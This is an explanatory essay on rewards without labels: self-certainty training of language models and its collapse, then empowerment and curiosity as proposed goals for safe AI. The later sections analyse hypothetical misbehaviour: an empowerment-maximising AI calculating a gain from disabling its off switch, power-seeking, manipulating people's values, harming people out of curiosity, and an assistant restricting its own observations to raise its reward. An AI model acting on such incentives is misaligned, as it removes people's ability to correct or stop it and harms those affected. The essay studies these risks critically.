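An answer with extreme certainty in three windows might have the highest average but would win only three of the ten comparisons. SIF also ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens, which blocks the easiest way to collapse. It skips problems where all remaining answers get the same reward.

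Lu and colleagues trained three small models for one pass through MATH and tested them on 12 sets of mathematics and science problems. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Reward during training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
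| Checked answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The comparison puts SIF at a disadvantage, because its scores come from the end of training while the other methods use the version that did best on validation problems. Choosing that version requires known answers, which these methods are supposed to do without. SIF still beat Intuitor on all three models. It also beat training on checked answers on both Qwen models, but that result is surprising, and I'd want to see the checked-answer training tuned separately before reading much into it.

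Simpler changes didn't prevent the collapse. Randomly discarding 40 per cent of the answers left Intuitor with a final accuracy of 15 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B, and rewarding only the two most confident answers to each problem left it with 6. (Each of these was a single run.)

SIF slows the decline, but there's no proof that it prevents it. With SIF, the accuracy of answers produced during training fell from 75.2 per cent midway to 71.1 at the end, while with Intuitor it fell from 68.6 to 24.6. The runs lasted only 115 steps and covered about 7,400 problems. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted nearly nine times as many steps before it collapsed, so SIF could still fail later. SIF will also reward an error if the model is confidently wrong in all ten windows.

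### Less variety, where curiosity seeks more

Prabhudesai and colleagues remark that exploration methods usually maximise entropy, while theirs minimises it. One of the rewards that He and colleagues tested is the average of ln π, the log-probability of each token the model chose. The version of the maximum occupancy principle that counts only the variety of actions rewards the exact opposite, −ln π.

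Rewarding a language model for its own confidence is more like SMiRL's reward for familiar situations, which an agent can earn by standing still if little changes around it. While a language model writes an answer, nothing changes except the text it writes. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to minimise entropy, it ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt was, much like an agent sitting in a dark room. The problems in the prompts vary, but the reward gives the model no reason to respond to them.

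Less variety is fine if the goal is to make a model reliable at things it can sometimes do already. Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, is a better guide than the average score to whether the model can also solve new problems. When Lu and colleagues used SIF on unlabelled test questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 13.2 points, and its pass@8 rose by 4.8. A second model gained 6.3 and 3.9 points.

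So the range of problems solved in eight attempts grew a little, and most of the gain was in reliability. Even the growth in pass@8 may partly reflect reliability, because the score can rise on problems the model could already solve occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has a 57 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight. If it learns to solve the problem half the time, that chance rises to 99.6 per cent.

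Some methods try to restore variety. SCOPE, which Lu and colleagues included in their comparison, can divide a model's answers into subgroups that vote separately, so more than one answer to a problem can earn a reward. It sets the subgroup size by weighing reward against diversity. Its average scores on the three models were 25.8, 35.4 and 44.0 per cent, compared with 27.1, 35.6 and 43.7 for plain voting, so the extra diversity brought no clear gain in accuracy.

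Other systems try to vary the questions. In several described by He and colleagues, one model writes problems and another solves them. R-Zero rewards the writer for problems on which the solver is about 50 per cent confident, and penalises repetition. CPMobius rewards the writer for changes in the solver's performance, which is close to Schmidhuber's learning progress. These curiosity-like rewards should keep the solver from practising the same easy problems. But the solver still learns from how often its own answers agree or how confident it is, so a writer that is good at finding hard problems may also find ones where the solver's most common answer is wrong.

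An outside check avoids this. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to verify answers before they count towards the label, so a common wrong answer can lose the vote. He et al. also expect more from rewards based on compilers and proof checkers, because these don't get worse as the model changes.

Training on confidence can still help when it comes before training on checked answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through MATH on self-certainty and a second pass on checked answers. The model reached 67.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 after two passes on checked answers. Using both rewards at the same time gave 63.2, slightly less than a single pass on checked answers.

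## Human empowerment and machine curiosity as proposals for safe AI

A very capable AI with a badly written goal could do a lot of harm, and nobody knows how to write down everything people value. Some people therefore hope a simple, general goal could stand in for human values, as an intrinsic goal stands in for a task reward. One proposal is an AI that gives people as many options as possible. Another is an AI that is curious about the world and protects people because they are interesting.

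### Options in place of values

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has made an ambitious case for the first proposal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any long-term goal requires the same things first, such as survival, health, knowledge and money. This is known as instrumental convergence.
2. Empowerment, the influence an agent's actions can have on its future, measures how well placed the agent is to pursue such goals, and usable approximations of it exist.
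3. A very capable AI will have a world model that includes other people as well as itself.
4. Engineers could therefore take an AI that maximises its own empowerment and have it maximise people's empowerment instead.
5. That AI would help people reach their long-term goals without having to know what the goals are.

The first premise depends on how patient people are. Suppose a person can have either a treat worth 20 today or an investment that pays 1 every year, starting now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the investment is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the person takes the treat, and their tastes determine which one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the investment is worth 100, and people with very different tastes all choose it. Cannell therefore claims only that empowerment can replace the long-term part of human values. He would have the AI learn short-term wants directly from people,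 which he expects to be easier.

### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

The experiments test the much smaller claim that an assistant can help someone without knowing their goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) put a simulated person in a grid, walled in by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes.

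Du and colleagues compared this with assistants that guessed the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
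| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the real one. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant did not guess a goal, so it could not guess wrong, but it was slower because it cleared space in general rather than a path to one place.

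Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Its reward was

r = task reward + c × empowerment of the player

They used the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulations instead of true empowerment, which would have taken too long to compute. With c = 0.001, players landed successfully in 33 per cent of games, compared with 17 per cent with a copilot trained on the task reward alone.

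This is a large improvement in a test with real players. But empowerment was only a bonus on top of the reward for landing, which both copilots earned. When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering is a sensible way to maximise empowerment, because a hovering lander can still go anywhere, unlike a landed one, but it makes the game impossible to win. Players' comments also suggest that the helpful copilot stabilised the lander partly by giving them less control over the side thrusters.

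### Measuring the influence a person really has

Counting random futures becomes impractical in larger environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions a person really takes instead of the most influence they could have. Their assistant's reward is approximately

r = log p(future | situation, person's action) − log p(future | situation)

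Suppose a person usually has a 25 per cent chance of ending up at the door, and turning left raises it to 50 per cent. If the person turns left and reaches the door, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1 bit. The assistant learns to create situations in which the person's actions make this kind of difference to where they end up.

They prove a link between this measure and how well people do. Under their assumptions,

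average reward of the person ≥ constant × √(effective empowerment)

so quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof requires a very patient assistant and an environment where every state is reachable. It also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. That last assumption does a lot of work. Real people don't care equally about all states of the world, and a good average over every conceivable goal can include a bad result for the goal a particular person has.

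In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the assistant worked with a program trained to imitate human players. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Guessing the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

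Effective empowerment did best in all three. The earlier method did far worse than a random assistant in the cramped room, so a poor approximation of empowerment can be worse than acting at random. Myers and colleagues didn't test their method with real people.

In one game, the assistant waited until its partner had put an onion into an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot would presumably have produced a meal sooner. The assistant helped with the pot its partner had chosen because it was rewarded for increasing the effect of its partner's actions.

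### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI and then have to repair the part that guessed their intentions wrongly. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer. The training data come from finished programs:

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
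2. Have a language model estimate how probable the rest of the program is, token by token.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation.

With a threshold of 80 per cent and tokens that have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, the cumulative probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.77. The assistant would learn to suggest the first three tokens and stop.

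In the user study, 18 people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other's, and they deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, though that result could easily be due to chance.

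Despite the higher acceptance rate, people accepted fewer suggestions from the empowerment assistant, roughly 17 of about 208 per person, compared with roughly 21 of about 333 from the other assistant. Its suggestions were also about half as long. People may have liked being interrupted less, and a well-chosen limit on length might give much of the same benefit. In tests with a simulated programmer, suggestions capped at 10 tokens were accepted about as often for two of the three models tried. But the programmer solved fewer problems with them, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

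The ICML 2026 abstract describes the method as learning from human-written text, but in these experiments a language model had written the training programs.

The study is good evidence that the training makes a coding assistant more pleasant to use, but very weak evidence for Cannell's larger claim. The training used the unpredictability of the next token, which is only an upper limit on how much the programmer's choice can influence what follows. It never measured how many options the programmer has after a suggestion. The programmer could also reject every suggestion, so the assistant had no power to take anything away. Cannell's argument concerns an AI that is more capable than people and plans over decades, and the effects of a mistake in its objective would be much harder to reject.

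### What people want besides options

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages them for that reason. Many of the things people value most are commitments, which are valuable partly because they close off alternatives.

Cannell replies that the lander hovers because the game is too short. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing would keep more options open than hovering. This argument works for the lander but not for the parents, whose commitment lasts for decades. The hardest case is a person who wants to die, since death leaves no options. Cannell thinks an AI with good values would prevent the death anyway. Critics answer that several countries allow assisted dying and that it is sometimes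 the right choice.

Short-term wants raise a similar problem. An AI that only counts options will always prefer that people save their money, because spending it on dinner uses up options. The same reasoning applies the next day, so the dinner never happens. Cannell proposes combining empowerment with short-term wants learned from people. But then the AI has to learn values after all, and somebody has to decide where the short term ends, since the AI will hover if it ends too early and hoard if it ends too late.

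Empowerment also doesn't distinguish influence from useful control. One critic imagines a person at a machine that scrambles whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Typing ten letters gives the person log₂ 26¹⁰, or about 47 bits, of influence, because each string leads to a different future. But the person doesn't know which string leads to which future, so they can't use this influence to get what they want. The formula for empowerment would give the same 47 bits if they knew how the machine scrambled the letters.

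Requiring that people understand the effects of their actions might fix this example. But someone has to notice a problem before they can fix it, and an AI that maximises the measure will search for the cases nobody has noticed.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worries that an AI might find it easiest to empower people by changing them. It could persuade them to care only about acquiring power, which would make them very good at keeping their options open. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI would find it more effective to create wealth for people itself, and that empowering somebody only makes sense if they remain the same person. The second reply requires defining what makes someone the same person, which is close to asking which of their values matter.

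### When one person's options cost another's

An assistant that empowers its user may disempower someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes. The assistant's reward did not take the bystander into account. The paper counted a bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

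They generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant and compared two goals. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Guesses the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

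The definition counts any loss, however small, so these rates call for some caution. An assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders would help them in some layouts and harm them in others, so a rate near 50 per cent isn't very alarming, but 96 per cent is. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

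Empowerment did better than guessing the goal when the assistant was powerful, but it still caused avoidable harm to the bystander. In one layout, the assistant could only push boxes, and it stopped permanently on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but freeing the bystander never benefited the user.

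To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's goal. They tested this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals.

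Cannell would similarly have an AI empower humanity as a whole. That requires deciding how much weight to give each of billions of people, and weighting everyone equally is also a choice. Myers and colleagues warn that an engineer could easily use the same method to empower one favoured person, or reverse its sign so that the AI minimises a political opponent's options.

### An AI that empowers itself

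The empowerment agents in earlier sections maximised their own options. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI assistant to empower itself would produce a general power-seeker.

An AI that maximises its own empowerment can have an incentive to disable its off switch, even if its goal doesn't mention one. Suppose the AI can bring about 16 different outcomes at every step, which gives it 4 bits of empowerment, and that it has none once switched off. With a discount factor of 0.99, an AI that can't be switched off expects a total of 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 bits. If people switch it off with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, the total is 4/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 37 bits. Disabling the switch therefore adds more than 360 bits to the expected total.

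An AI with almost any other long-term goal might also resist being switched off, since options are useful for most goals. But an AI that wants to build a bridge would presumably use its resources to build it at some point, whereas an AI whose final goal is its own empowerment has no project to use them for. A far-sighted agent also has more reason to compete with people. In a maze, a short-sighted agent is content at any junction, while a far-sighted one prefers the few places from which it can reach everything, which are the same places other far-sighted agents prefer.

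An AI that empowers people doesn't entirely escape this problem, because it may need power of its own to help them. Cannell expects the early plans of selfish and altruistic AIs to look alike, so people couldn't tell the two apart by watching them. He suggests testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings. He also argues that a truly altruistic AI would give people power over itself, since that adds to their options. It seems plausible that such an AI would give people an off switch, but less clear that it would let them use it, because they would then lose all the options it was providing.

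### Curiosity as a reason to keep people alive

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it curious. He argued that a superintelligent AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

An AI can find people interesting and study them without looking after them. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating and have bred and killed enormous numbers of them. Byrnes imagines an AI that hesitates to rescue him from a fire because it wants to see how people behave when they are burning. If an AI whose goal is information gain learns 2 bits a day by quietly watching a town and 5 bits by cutting off its water, it would have reason to cut off the water. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent would also prefer to do so.

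A curious AI's interest can also fade. The curious robot arm trained by Groth and colleagues stopped lifting its red cube once it could predict the result, and it would be strange to make humanity's safety depend on a reward designed to shrink in this way. People are much harder to predict than a cube, but the AI would still eventually lose interest in them unless they remained more surprising than anything else it could find or make. Rewarding plain prediction error would avoid the fading, but the AI could then be as attracted to television static, which it can never predict, as to a city.

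Musk and xAI have since talked more about seeking truth than about curiosity. The company's risk management framework of August 2025 relies on safeguards against misuse and on tests, including one that measures how often its models lie. Honesty is useful in an AI, but an AI could still want to know the truth about people without caring about their wellbeing.

### A drive that may be useful and unsafe

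Byrnes thinks that capable AI trained by reinforcement learning will probably need a curiosity drive, at least early on. He points to games like Montezuma's Revenge, where curiosity helped agents find rare rewards, and to animals much simpler than humans that seem to have such a drive. But he thinks the drive makes alignment harder, because it gives the AI a goal of its own that can conflict with what people want.

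Byrnes suggests that engineers might be able to turn the curiosity drive off once the AI is intelligent enough. A chess program doesn't need a built-in drive to protect its queen, since it can learn that losing the queen usually loses the game. Likewise, an AI that wants to help people can work out that it needs more information and look for it, as people do when they read a very boring book because they need what's in it. One critic replies that without curiosity the AI might overlook something important, such as a fire hose near a burning house. Byrnes answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice this weakness and correct for it.

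His distinction between curiosity as a goal and information-seeking as a means seems right. It is less certain how much capability depends on a built-in drive, since Ali Taïga and colleagues found that the gains on Montezuma's Revenge mostly didn't carry over to other games. If the drive isn't essential, there is even less reason to accept the risk.

### Whether the problem goes away or moves

Replacing a hand-written reward with a general goal removes one kind of mistake. In the grid with the blocks, the empowerment assistant needed no list of goals, so it couldn't fail because of a wrong list.

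But the designer still has to decide whose actions count, what counts as a different outcome, how far ahead to look and how much weight to give the result. In two studies, people's own goals influenced these settings. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose 0.001, judging each by successful landings, which were the task itself. Ellis and colleagues used a probability threshold of about 80 per cent with simulated programmers but about 6 per cent with real ones, after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer the lower threshold.

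The measurements can also go wrong. Myers and colleagues assume that the assistant sees everything the person does, and they warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its reward without helping anyone. A mistake in a formula meant to replace human values would be more serious than one in a hand-written reward for washing dishes, because it would affect everything the AI does, and the people affected may by then have little power to correct it.
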